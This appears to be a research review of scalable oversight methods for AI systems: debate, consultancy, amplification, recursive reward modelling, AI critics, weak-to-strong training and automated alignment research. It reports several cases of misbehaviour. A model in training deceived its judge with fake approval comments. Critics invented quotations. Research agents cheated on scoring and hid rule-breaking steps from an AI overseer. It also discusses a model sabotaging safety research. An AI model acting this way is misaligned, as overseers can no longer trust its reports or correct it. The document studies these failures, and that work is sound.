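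Longer debates between skilled people worked better. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), human debaters could quote from a story that the human judges could not see. Judges chose the right answer 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultancy. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) attributes many of the errors in consultancies to the consultant obscuring the relevant evidence. In a debate, an opponent who has read the same story can point to the missing passage.

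*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used language models as debaters. Model judges were right 76% of the time and human judges 88%, compared with 48% and 60% for judges who had no help. Judges became more accurate when the researchers made the debaters more persuasive, by generating many arguments and keeping the ones a judge preferred. More persuasive consultants made judges less accurate, because judges agreed with them more often whether the consultants were right or wrong.

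That contrast is some of the best evidence for Irving and colleagues' hypothesis that lying is harder than refuting a lie. It suggests that greater persuasive skill helps the true side more than the false one, as long as someone argues back.

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained a model by having it debate itself. Model judges became more accurate when the debaters had this training, but training consultants to persuade brought no such gain. The strongest alternative to debate that they tested was double consultancy, in which the judge reads separate cases for opposite answers and neither side responds to the other. Part of debate's benefit may therefore come from hearing both sides.

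In all these experiments, the debaters had information that the judge lacked. A debater who quotes the decisive sentence has nearly won, and the judge need not follow any difficult reasoning. But people overseeing a very capable AI system may have all the evidence and still not understand it. Hidden evidence can also make judges easier to fool. *Debating for Better Reasoning* (2025), which tested debates about pictures the judge could not see, warns that an eloquent model can mislead the judge by describing things that are not in the picture.

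### Judges who can see everything

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, extended the experiments from stories hidden from the judge to mathematics, programming and logic, with weaker language models judging stronger ones. Judges did better with debate than with consultancy when the consultant had to argue for the wrong answer half the time. But when the debaters had no information that the judge lacked, debate did not consistently beat having the judge answer the question alone.

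Forcing a consultant to lie half the time also makes consultancy look worse than it would be in practice. In open consultancy, the AI system chooses which answer to defend. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) used this fairer comparison on 976 programming problems and 120 logic puzzles that involve working out the rule that changes one grid into another. One model proposed a solution and argued for it. In the debate version, a critic could agree or disagree with the solution, and the judge saw the problem, the solution and the arguments.

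The experiment used five pairs of models, each with a stronger debater and a weaker judge. Its measure was macro-F1, which gives equal weight to the judge's performance on right and wrong solutions, so a judge can't do well by accepting everything.

| Task | Debaters | Judge | Change in score from consultancy to debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +7 to +14 points, depending on the judge's instructions |
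| Logic puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14 points |
| Logic puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | +16 points |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1 point (within chance) |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | no change |

Where debate helped, the share of wrong solutions that judges accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, and they rejected about as many right ones as before. This improvement is useful for training, where the judge's verdicts decide the reward.

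In the successful pairs, unlike the others, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. Among the correct verdicts that the researchers reviewed, the small gpt-oss judge had worked through the problem itself in 67% to 82% of those from consultancies, but in only 16% to 31% of those from debates. In debates it had begun to summarise the critic instead, so it gained little from having one.

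Five pairs are too few to establish a rule. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, later added mathematics problems and reported that debate helps when the judge is above some threshold of ability. Debate is meant for weak judges, who need help most, but these results suggest that a judge can be too weak to benefit from it.

The back-and-forth had almost no effect on verdicts in these tests. When Elasky and colleagues removed every speech after the critic's opening, judges in the successful pairs gave the same verdict 94% to 99% of the time. Asking one independent critic to look at an answer once may therefore replace a full debate with less effort, at least when a judge only has to label answers. Later speeches might still be useful in training, where a debater trained to face replies might argue differently from the start.

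### Judges with opinions of their own

The judges in Michael and colleagues' experiment had no strong views about the stories they were asked about, but people judging an AI system will often have views on both the question and the system.

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people with mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19 judged factual claims about the disease. Debate raised their accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%. Sceptics improved from 62.0% to 69.0% with debate and from 59.3% to 64.3% with consultancy, but the difference between the two methods could be due to chance.

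Carro, Mester and colleagues recruited 507 people for the experiments in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026). The experiments covered ten scientific and technical subjects, such as supersonic airliners, and no text was hidden from the judges. About half of the participants began with a false general belief about the subject. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then debated a more specific claim, with three short turns each. The researchers also used language models as judges.

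| Judge | Method | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People | Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Groups of people, votes weighted by confidence | Debate | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | Debate | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Debate | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | Debate | 72.3% | 47.5% |

People gained from debate, but 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing. The debate group started ten points lower than the consultancy group, which left it more room to improve. The percentages are consistent with groups of only about ninety and eighty people, so the nine-point gap between them at the end could easily be chance. The evidence that debate improved people's answers is stronger than the evidence that it beat consultancy.

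Voting was more accurate than individual judgement, and discussing the question after the debate did not improve accuracy (63.0% before and 62.2% after). Confidence also predicted accuracy. Among people who judged alone or in discussion groups, those who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100 after the debate were right 74% of the time. Developers might therefore use only the confident verdicts, though this would exclude most judgements and perhaps the hardest questions.

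Language models were less predictable judges than people. When the researchers instructed Claude Sonnet 4 to hold a false belief about the subject, debate lowered its accuracy from 13.1% to 8.1%. When they gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the same kind of instruction, debate raised its accuracy from 3.5% to 20.2%. This matters because developers expect to use models instead of people for most judging, and a model that usually agrees with people might still react to debates quite differently.

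In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) asked whether oversight does better than simply trusting the AI system. Confirmation bias is the tendency to favour information that supports what one already thinks. A related problem, automation bias, is the tendency to assume that a machine is right. Both may be strong in people who believe that the system they are checking knows more than they do.

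In their first study, 192 people each answered four questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers. People made a guess, talked to GPT-3.5, and answered again. Before talking to the model, half of them read arguments it had written for both answers, which amounts to a very short debate. When asked directly, GPT-3.5 had answered exactly three of each person's four questions correctly, and the researchers told participants that it was usually but not always right.

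Talking to the model raised people's accuracy from 55% to 71%. They would have scored 75% if they had always accepted the model's original answers. People who read both arguments scored 73%, compared with 69% for the others, a difference that could be due to chance. But the arguments did help when the model was wrong.

Across both groups, people reached the right answer in 72 of the 192 cases in which the model's original answer was wrong. In 20 of these, the model had switched to the right answer during the conversation. In another 40, people caught the model contradicting itself, or worked out the answer by questioning the model in several ways. Recchia and colleagues point out that these methods wouldn't work on a competently deceptive model, or on one whose mistakes were consistent with each other.

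The second study gave people much more time, about twenty minutes of online research per question. The researchers paid 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each. Everybody saw GPT-4's answer, which was right 75% of the time, and half of them also received a list of things to check, written by the same model. People with the list scored 73% and people without it 74%. After their research, both groups were more confident in the model's answers, even the wrong ones.

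This second study did not test debate, since nobody argued for the other answer, but it shows how hard it is for a judge to do better than just trusting a system that is usually right. Most debate experiments avoid this difficulty by design. If a consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time, a judge who always believes it scores only 50%, which is easy to improve on.

But average accuracy is also a poor measure of oversight. An overseer is useful mainly when the system is wrong, and in the first study the arguments for both answers helped in exactly those cases. Kenton and colleagues found a similar pattern with model judges, which did better in open debate than in open consultancy when the overseen model was wrong, and worse when it was right. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm each kind of error does. A hospital might accept some needless delays to catch more bad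 prescriptions, but a company using AI to sort its mail probably would not.

Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed a 2022 experiment in which people working with an AI model had beaten both unaided people and the model alone. On general-knowledge questions, people did worse when they had longer conversations with the model. They probably succeeded partly by answering when they knew the answer and deferring to the model when they did not. This advantage shrinks as models learn more of what people know.

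### Training with debate

Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a way to train AI systems, but most experiments so far have only measured whether it helps a judge. Debate could help a judge in these experiments and still fail as a training method, because an AI system in training has thousands of attempts to find out what fools the judge. Learning to exploit a flaw in the reward in this way is called reward hacking.

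Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on difficult mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. In one setup, the judge read each solution and decided whether to reward it. In the debate setup, the same model also learned to play a critic, which the judge rewarded for showing that the solution was wrong. The researchers knew the right answers but used them only to measure progress.

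Without a critic, the model soon learned to deceive the judge by writing comments as if it were the judge approving the solution. By 30% of the way through training, it was doing this about 90% of the time. Its rewards kept rising while its answers got worse. With a critic, the judge's accuracy held roughly steady for much longer, and the model kept its gains. At their best, the debate-trained model solved 74.7% of new problems and the model trained without a critic solved 72.6%. A model trained on the correct answers reached 77.3%.

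The two-point difference is modest. Keeping the gains matters more, because developers who don't know the right answers can't tell when to stop training. But the result depended on limiting the critic to 150 words. Without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer attacks and won on almost every problem, because the judge tended to favour length. Kenton and colleagues think debate training probably teaches players to fool the judge unless designers restrict them. But a short limit also stops an honest critic from explaining a subtle mistake.

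A judge that could not reason at length did worse. The critic invented quotations and accused correct solutions of misreading the problem, and the judge often accepted these claims. Letting the other side reply brought the trained model's accuracy almost back to the level it reached with the better judge. So allowing a reply may be useful in training, even though it changed few verdicts in Elasky and colleagues' tests.

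Wells and colleagues (2026) saw critics learn similar tricks in *Research update: RL on debate games*, where they trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model on competition mathematics with a smaller Llama model as judge. The critic learned to condemn every solution in harsh language. In a longer version of the debate, it first agreed that the solution looked correct, then denounced it in the final turn, when nobody could reply. The judge rejected more and more correct solutions. Even so, the solutions kept improving, because the best available solution was still the most likely to survive the attack.

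A debate can therefore teach a system to give better answers even when the judge is bad and the critic is dishonest. This is somewhat reassuring if people only want the answers, but not if they also rely on the judge's verdicts, for instance to decide whether to use a system, or if the same model both gives the answers and criticizes them, and learns to lie as a critic.

Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization* (2026) imitated training with less computation by sampling many answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and selecting those a weaker judge scored highest. On programming problems, this selection made the chosen answers less accurate, and adding a critic prevented the decline. Selecting the most effective critiques instead of using ordinary ones made no measurable difference. Rebuttals helped on programming problems and puzzles but lowered accuracy on formal proofs.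 The tests used only 28 selected questions, and the debaters could not think before writing, so better critics might still help with harder questions or stronger selection.

The theorems about debate rely on an opponent that tries as hard as it can to win. If such an opponent did not help judges more than an ordinary critic, the method would look less like the theory. In these tests, an ordinary critic that had read the answer with some care was about as useful.

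### Debaters with no aims of their own

These experiments support the claim that a judge can sometimes get better answers from AI systems without trusting any of them. They provide much less evidence about control, because the debaters had no goals of their own. In most of the experiments on judges, the researchers told a model which answer to defend. The model gained nothing outside the game if a judge believed it, and it could affect only the transcript.

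Models trained to be truthful may also lie poorly when asked to. Carro and colleagues required each debater to keep to a consistent line of argument, partly because two such models might otherwise end up arguing for the same position in different words. If debaters assigned to lie do it badly, experiments will exaggerate the advantage of arguing for the truth.

A system with its own aims could also lie only on subjects that confuse the judge, much as an agent could learn which dangerous prescriptions its monitor misses. If it lied rarely, the judge's average accuracy would barely change. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) proposes instead measuring how strongly a method rewards telling the truth over deceiving the judge. This is closer to what people need to know because it indicates whether the system would learn to be truthful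 or deceptive.

Another limitation is that researchers need questions whose answers they can check, such as mathematics problems, while the hardest oversight concerns research plans and value judgements with no known correct answers. Michael and colleagues warn that on some questions the best strategy for both debaters might be to make arguments too complex for the judge, which would end in a stalemate. No experiment with today's models and human judges reproduces the gap between people and a far more capable system.

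Kenton and colleagues ran a limited test of debaters that work against the judge. They instructed the model to give wrong answers, and in some runs also instructed the critic to mislead the judge. At first the model obeyed, sometimes clumsily, writing that it was supposed to give a wrong answer. As training went on, it ignored the instruction and solved the problems, because correct solutions won more often, and it became about as accurate as a model without the instruction. Training can overcome an instruction more easily than an aim that a system acquired in earlier training and has reason to hide. Kenton and colleagues call their test relatively mild and leave learned misalignment to future work.

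## Can each AI system help to train and check a stronger successor?

Debate's designers want it to work even if people trust neither AI system. Recursive oversight starts instead from a system that people do trust and works upwards in small steps. The reasoning resembles a proof by induction, in which a mathematician proves a claim for the first whole number and then proves that if it holds for any number, it also holds for the next:

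1. People can check the first AI system by themselves, well enough to trust it.
2. If people can trust an AI system, its help lets them train and check a slightly more capable one well enough to trust that one too.

Conclusion: people can come to trust very capable AI systems by taking enough small steps.

This would end the regress in the inheritance argument, because the chain of overseers would start with a system that people can control by themselves. But the first system must really be aligned, the steps must be small enough for each helper to judge, and no system may pass a hidden flaw to its successor. Even if each step works "well enough", small failures can build up over many steps.

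### Amplification

Christiano's version of the idea is iterated amplification. A person answers a hard question by splitting it into easier ones, giving those to copies of an AI system, and combining the answers. The system then learns to give the combined answer directly, which makes each copy a better helper in the next round. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) tested the method on simple puzzles in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*.

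Suppose an editor has to judge a summary of a 200,000-word novel but has no time to read the novel. One solution is to train a system that writes summaries the editor can trust, then compare its summary with the one being judged.

1. The editor summarises single passages of 2,000 words in 200 words each, and the system learns to imitate this.
2. The editor takes a 20,000-word part of the novel, has ten copies of the system summarise ten passages, and combines the results into one summary.
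3. The system learns to write that summary in one go from the 20,000 words.
4. The editor gives ten copies of the improved system 20,000 words each and combines their summaries into a summary of the whole novel, which the system also learns to write in one go.

The editor never reads more than 2,000 words at a time, because ten short summaries together are as long as one passage. The finished system imitates what 111 editors would do, with a hundred summarising passages, ten combining those summaries, and one combining the results. Nobody has an independent measure of which events in a novel matter, so the system also has to learn the editor's standards from the way the editor combines the pieces.

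The method assumes that a person working with several copies can do better than one copy alone. Christiano and colleagues point out that the improvement can be small, because even if ten copies together do only 10% better than one, the system still has something to learn from. They also think copies of an AI system are easier to organise than office staff, since nobody has to manage their incentives or conflicting preferences. That advantage exists only if the copies have no aims of their own, which an overseer needs to find out.

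In the experiments, a simple program took the person's place and split up the questions. In one puzzle, the AI system had to work out where an item ended up after the same shuffle of 64 items was repeated. To find the item's position after 40 shuffles, the program asked where it would be after 20, and then where an item starting from there would be after 20 more. The AI system learned all five puzzles almost as quickly as one trained on correct answers. It needed 6,000 to 24,000 demonstrations of how to split a question, while training on correct answers took tens of millions of examples.

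These puzzles divide neatly into parts, so the results don't show that people can divide up real problems in the same way. Errors also spread from one level of difficulty to the next. An answer depends on several answers from the level below, so the program and its helpers were slightly less accurate at each level than the helpers had been one level down.

A system trained by imitation might write a summary like the editor's and still have learned an aim that affects its behaviour only in other situations. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) therefore adds inspections to amplification. Each time the training target changes, the person and the AI helpers who produce the new target also examine the system learning from it.

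### Recursive reward modelling

In amplification, the person helps to produce the answers that the system imitates. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, proposed a related method in which the person only has to judge results. The person rates an AI agent's work, a separate program called a reward model learns to predict those ratings, and the agent trains to earn high predicted ratings. For harder tasks, an agent trained earlier helps the person to judge. In the editor's case, this might go as follows:

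1. Agent A₁ learns to find the passage in a novel that supports or contradicts a given sentence. The editor can rate this alone by reading the passage.
2. Agent A₂ learns to summarise whole novels. A₁ finds the relevant passage for each sentence of a summary, and the editor uses these to rate the summary.
3. Agent A₃ learns to write novels. A₂ summarises each draft so that the editor can judge the plot without reading everything.

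Each agent's job has to be simpler than the next one's. Leike and colleagues assume that for many tasks, judging a result is easier than producing it. They note that this can fail for yes-or-no questions, where checking the answer may take as much work as finding it. Asking the agent to explain its answer usually helps, because checking an explanation is easier than coming up with one.

The person also has to make sure that the helpers check every aspect of the work. In the example, A₁ checks the sentences in the summary but doesn't check for missing events, so A₂ could earn high ratings by omitting whatever is hard to describe accurately. Leike and colleagues suggest having one agent propose a list of things to check and another look for gaps in the list.

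Training makes such gaps more serious. Leike and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with Atari video games, in which researchers trained a new agent against a reward model that they had stopped updating. The agent's predicted reward kept rising while its actual game score fell sharply, because it had learned to exploit the reward model's mistakes. Continuing to collect human ratings during training lets people spot and correct such tricks. In a long chain, though, the ratings depend more and more on the earlier agents and less on the person.

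Leike and colleagues compare the method to a company in which each manager has to evaluate only their own direct reports. The method could fail as real companies sometimes do, since a fraud can survive for years if every manager sees only what the staff below chose to write down. The researchers leave open whether mistakes grow from one agent to the next or training can dampen them. If people could limit the growth, they say, an argument like a proof by induction could support the claim that the whole chain is aligned.

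### What happened with real books

Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, tried something close to the editor's method with a version of OpenAI's language model GPT-3. A fixed rule cut each book into sections. The model summarised the sections, then groups of those summaries, and so on until it had summarised the whole book. To train it, people wrote and compared summaries at the different levels. Collecting the same kind of training data from people who had read entire books would have cost over fifty times as much per example.

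The researchers tested the model on forty popular books published in 2020 and paid two people to read each one. On a seven-point scale, these readers gave a 6 to over 5% of the best model's summaries and a 5 to over 15%. Some human summaries received the same scores, but the model's were much worse on average, and many read like lists of events. Its best summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* began with his election as president and left out his childhood, marriage and early career.

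The scores for whole books were lower than those for any separate step, as one would expect if mistakes in the early steps carry through to the final summary. During training, people judged a combined summary against the shorter summaries it came from, not against the book. If one of those shorter summaries was wrong, the combined summary could repeat the mistake and still get full marks.

Dividing up the work caused some mistakes. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, somebody asks for the heroine's hand, and the rest of the chapter makes clear that this is for a dance. The model saw only that passage and reported a marriage proposal. A growing resentment between two characters might also show only in details too minor for any chapter summary, so it would be missing from the final summary even if every step was done well.

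Wu and colleagues found that extra training on the upper levels did not help, and their last model of this kind was noticeably worse than the one before. But the chain of summaries helped with oversight, because a person who doubted a statement in the final summary could trace it down through the levels to the original text.

Current models can read a whole novel at once, so nobody needs this method for novels any more. But the same difficulty arises whenever a job is too large or too hard for the checker to examine directly, such as a year's work by thousands of AI agents.

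### AI critics

Another way to help a judge is to point out flaws. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained a model to summarise texts and to criticise summaries. In one example, the model criticised a summary that placed a story in a medieval kingdom for not mentioning that the kingdom was in a video game. People who saw the model's criticisms found about 50% more flaws than people who didn't. They also found the intended flaw 50% more often in summaries that people had written to mislead.

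Larger models wrote summaries that were harder to criticise, but they were also better at criticising their own work. This is encouraging for the induction, which works only if models' ability to check work keeps up with their ability to produce it.

Saunders and colleagues also compared how well a model could detect flawed answers with how well it could explain the flaws. They found no clear sign that the gap between the two narrowed in larger models, so a model may detect a problem that it doesn't explain. In these experiments, the model was most likely not very good at explaining. But a capable system that deliberately withheld flaws it had detected would produce the same result, and a person reading its criticisms could not easily tell which was the cause.

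McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, studied criticism of computer programs rather than summaries. They asked contractors to hide subtle mistakes in code written by ChatGPT and describe each one. They then trained CriticGPT, a relative of GPT-4, on contractors' ratings of its criticisms. Because the contractors had planted the mistakes, they knew whether a criticism had found them.

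One program was supposed to open only files inside a folder called "/safedir". It checked whether the file's path began with "/safedir", so a file in a folder called "/safedir2" would also pass. CriticGPT pointed this out and suggested a safer check.

CriticGPT found many more of the planted mistakes than paid reviewers, although the reviewers typically had five years' experience with the programming language and spent about fifty minutes on each program. On mistakes that ChatGPT had made naturally, contractors preferred the model's criticisms to human ones 63% of the time. CriticGPT also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that people had rated flawless. It sometimes reported mistakes that did not exist, which could lead a person to change good code. Contractors working with CriticGPT caught about as many mistakes as it did alone and made fewer false reports.

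This is good evidence that one AI system can help people to check another of similar ability. But the training depended on mistakes that people could plant and describe. If a later system made mistakes that no person understood, nobody could plant examples to train its critic.

*Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) tries to get round this by having people judge criticisms of criticisms. The editor might be unable to judge the summary, or perhaps even a criticism of it, but could still judge whether a reply to the criticism is fair. If each level is easier than the one below, people can keep going up until they reach a question they can answer. The paper reports that criticising a criticism was easier than criticising the original work, and that this pattern continued at higher levels, in experiments with people, with AI systems and with both.

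The editor may also learn less from the answer to an easier question. If the first critic overlooks a chapter missing from the summary, a second critic who reads only the first criticism has nothing to object to. Someone has to compare the summary with the novel to notice the omission, which is the hard job that the extra levels were meant to avoid.

### Weak supervisors and strong students

All these methods try to improve the judge. Perhaps a strong system could instead learn the right behaviour from a judge who is often wrong. Suppose a beginner sorts a thousand bird photographs into warblers and finches and makes many mistakes. An ornithologist who sees the two piles will soon realise that the beginner was trying to separate warblers from finches, and can then sort new photographs more accurately than the beginner.

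Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested whether AI systems do this, with a small model in the place of human supervisors and a large model in the place of a superhuman system. The experiment had three steps. They trained the small model on correct answers, trained the large model on the small model's answers, mistakes included, and trained another copy of the large model on correct answers to see how well it could do. They then calculated the performance gap recovered:

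performance gap recovered = (student's score − supervisor's score) ÷ (best possible score − supervisor's score)

Here the "best possible score" is what the large model scores when trained on correct answers. If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 75% and the large model trained on correct answers 90%, the student has recovered 15 points of a 30-point gap, or 0.5. A student that only copied its supervisor would recover none of the gap, or 0.

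When a supervisor about as capable as GPT-2 trained GPT-4 on language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the performance gap between the two models. One change to the training raised this to nearly 80%. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) explains that the change reinforces the strong model's confidence in its own predictions, which makes it less likely to copy its supervisor's errors.

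Making the student more confident in its own view is risky for alignment. It helps when the student is right and the supervisor is wrong, which was usually the case when GPT-4 disagreed with a much weaker model about a factual question. If the two disagree because the student has different aims, it would make the problem worse.

Results were also worst on the task closest to alignment, predicting which of two ChatGPT replies people would prefer. Burns and colleagues concluded that today's method of training on human ratings will probably perform poorly for superhuman models without further work.

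They also gave two reasons why the real problem may be harder. First, a superhuman system will probably understand in detail how people judge things, so it might find human mistakes easy to imitate, while GPT-4 had little reason to have learned the particular mistakes of a small model. Second, GPT-4's original training text was full of competent human work, so it was already familiar with the right way to do each task, but no examples of superhuman work exist for a future system to learn from.

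Small steps matter most for the induction, and the evidence on them is fairly consistent. Burns and colleagues got their best results on chess puzzles by training a series of intermediate models, each supervising the next. *Co-Supervised Learning* (2024) found that, in image recognition, the student recovered a large share of the gap between the supervisor's performance and the student's potential when that gap was small, and a steadily smaller share as the supervisor got worse.

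*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives theoretical limits on the student's errors, which depend mainly on the supervisor and the training objective. The supervisor has to be accurate and well calibrated, and too much training makes the student copy the supervisor's mistakes. Small steps in capability between supervisor and student therefore help, but each supervisor still has to be good.

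### AI systems that do alignment research

An AI system could also invent better ways to train its successor. Anthropic tested this on the weak-to-strong problem. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 a weak model and a stronger one, and asked them to recover as much of the performance gap between the two as possible. The agents proposed ideas, ran experiments and shared results on a forum.

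The task was to predict which chat replies people preferred. Two of the human researchers had spent seven days tuning four existing methods and recovered 23% of the gap. The agents reached 97% in five more days, or 800 hours of combined work. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* puts the cost at about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

One of the agents' methods also worked on mathematics and programming, and another worked on mathematics but failed on programming. When the researchers adapted one of the best ideas to Claude Sonnet 4 and Anthropic's training system, the gain was half a point, which could have been chance. The two models in the original experiment were much smaller, and the agents' ideas tended to exploit features of the particular models and data.

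The agents also cheated. On mathematics, one noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct, so it could do well without using the weak supervisor. Others reran the same method with different random settings and kept the luckiest result. They could do this because they could check their results as often as they liked with a scoring program that had the right answers. Limiting the number of attempts stopped the cheating only when the limit was as strict as about ten attempts in hundreds of hours of work.

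The scoring program is the main reason for caution about the 97%. It let the agents find their methods by repeatedly checking against the right answers, but weak supervision is supposed to help when nobody knows those answers. Wen and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck for such research is shifting from coming up with ideas to designing good tests.

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) later applied the same approach to ten known kinds of misbehaviour, including deception and giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for training methods that reduced each problem in small models without making them less capable. Each method was judged by how much of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score it closed. The best methods closed 82% of the gap for deception and 26% for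 giving in to users. The best method for each of the ten problems also improved scores on a test the agents had never seen, and worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

The researchers compared these methods with ideas from 28 people who had worked in AI safety for an average of two and a half years. The agents overtook the best human ideas after about six hours. The people had up to eight hours to develop an idea and could not test and improve it, while the agents could try dozens of ideas. More surprisingly, agents that started from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own.

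In the part of the study closest to the induction, Claude Sonnet 5 acted as the researcher and trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. After training on only about 2,400 examples, the early version scored close to the released model on the same ten problems. Chen and colleagues warn that this is not evidence about the model's alignment in general.

Monitoring caught cheating in 2.4% of the 1,601 agent runs examined, or about 38. This figure excludes any cheating that the monitoring missed. Some agents tried to deceive their AI overseer, another copy of Claude Opus 4.8, by hiding a step that broke the rules so that their method would pass its review.

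Chen and colleagues chose these ten problems partly because objective tests exist for them. They cite an argument by Bowkis and colleagues that an automated researcher can be dangerous without such tests, because human judgement is flawed and errors would get through. Scalable oversight is one of their examples of a task that is hard to supervise for this reason. So far, the evidence is therefore strongest for alignment research that people could check anyway.

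### The dispute over handing over the work

Optimists think the induction has already begun. Today's best models seem well behaved, so developers have a reasonable first system. The next model will be only slightly more capable, and for most of its training it will be less capable than the current one, which gives the current one time to shape it. Optimists also expect to survive some failures and learn from them, as engineers learn from a bridge that collapses. This expectation assumes that no single new model can do irreversible damage.

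Critics answer that a misaligned model wouldn't need to seize power to do lasting harm. If developers rely on it for safety research, it could quietly make its successor loyal to its own aims and leave the successor to pursue them. It might spoil an experiment just by reversing a plus or minus sign in the code, which wouldn't require a long chain of suspicious reasoning.

The two sides also disagree about whether the steps will stay small. Suppose one model can do tasks that take a person two hours, the next can do four-hour tasks, and the one after that eight-hour tasks. The steps grow when measured in hours, but each model always handles tasks twice as long as the last one could. The ratio is the right measure if a four-hour task can always be split into two-hour tasks that the older model can check. But the work of overseeing a cleverer system may not split up like that, because a deception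 can depend on how the two halves fit together. The experience with *Pride and Prejudice* suggests that this problem can arise in practice.

In *Six Thoughts on AI Safety*, the computer scientist Boaz Barak doubts a more ambitious plan to build an AI system that is expert at AI research, have it solve alignment, and only then release powerful AI. One of his two main reasons is that AI will already be in wide use, including in dangerous applications, by the time a truly superhuman safety researcher exists, because AI abilities improve unevenly and many companies release systems as they go.

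His other reason is that he expects safety, like computer security, to need many layers of protection rather than one brilliant idea, and people have to build some of those layers in advance. An AI system that finds a flaw in a program is of little use if the program's owner has no way to send out a repair. Adoption is also slow. Experts knew in 1996 of weaknesses in MD5, a method for checking that nobody has altered a file, but many systems still used it in 2020. An AI system doing research would also have to read websites and use other people's software, which would give attackers a way in.

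Barak supports using AI for safety research, and wants developers to devote a fixed, large share of their computing power to safety at all times. His objections apply more to waiting for an AI scientist than to the induction, which can proceed while companies release products. But the timing problem affects the induction too. If a company releases each model as soon as it is ready, a flaw reaches the public before the next model can help find it.

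### Flaws that pass down the chain

The optimists' first premise is that current models are good enough to start from. The 2026 edition of the Singapore Consensus treats this as unsettled, calling the alignment of AI overseers "itself unverified", a problem that grows as companies rely more on these overseers. People trust current models mostly because they behave well in tests, which a model with a hidden flaw might also pass.

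A blind spot could spread through a chain of AI systems even if none of them had bad intentions. Suppose the first system tends to miss the "/safedir" mistake, and developers use it to judge the second system's code during training. Code with that mistake earns rewards, so the second system writes more of it. The second system also learns to treat such code as normal, so when it judges the third system, it passes the habit on. The inspections in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* might not help, because the helpers that carry them out have been through the same training as the system they inspect.

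People can break this pattern by checking some of the work without AI help and without telling the systems which parts. A sample of a few hundred programs would probably reveal a common mistake, as long as people can still recognise it. They could also use an AI checker from another company, which may miss different mistakes. Leike and colleagues suggest using groups of agents for a similar reason, and also training agents to look for and counteract earlier mistakes. None of this helps much against a flaw that people don't understand and that every available AI system shares.

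The second edition of the Singapore Consensus also warns that methods for overseeing stronger systems can help developers build systems that people can't reliably monitor. In weak-to-strong training, for example, recovering more of the performance gap between the weak supervisor and the strong model's full ability makes the model more useful, whether or not it improves the model's aims. A company encouraged by such results could train successive generations quickly and find out late that an early step had failed. Developers could get some warning by planting a known flaw in one model, as McAleese and colleagues planted mistakes in code, and counting how many generations the flaw survives.

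## How likely is a chain of AI overseers to hold?

Smaller steps make each overseer's job easier, but they also add more steps that can fail. If each of ten steps works nine times in ten, and the steps fail independently, all ten work only about 35% of the time. So the case for recursive oversight depends on how quickly each step's chance of success rises as the steps get smaller.

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Joshua Engels, David Baek, Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark tried to estimate how likely recursive oversight, which they call nested scalable oversight, is to hold. They wanted figures that people could compare with the standards for other dangerous technologies. US regulators, for example, want a nuclear reactor to have less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of core damage each year.

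### Rating both sides

The researchers treat each step of oversight as a game that one of two players wins. The Guard is the overseer, and the Houdini is the overseen system, which tries to get past the Guard.

To compare players, they used Elo ratings, which come from chess. The difference between two ratings predicts how often each player wins. Equal players each win half the time, a player who is 200 points ahead wins 76% of the time, and one who is 400 points ahead wins 91%. If the Guard's rating is E_G and the Houdini's is E_H, the Guard wins with probability

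p = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G) / 400))

Each AI model has two ratings in each game, because a model may be better at hiding a crime than at solving one. The researchers also use a measure of overall ability, which they call general Elo, from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and pick the better one.

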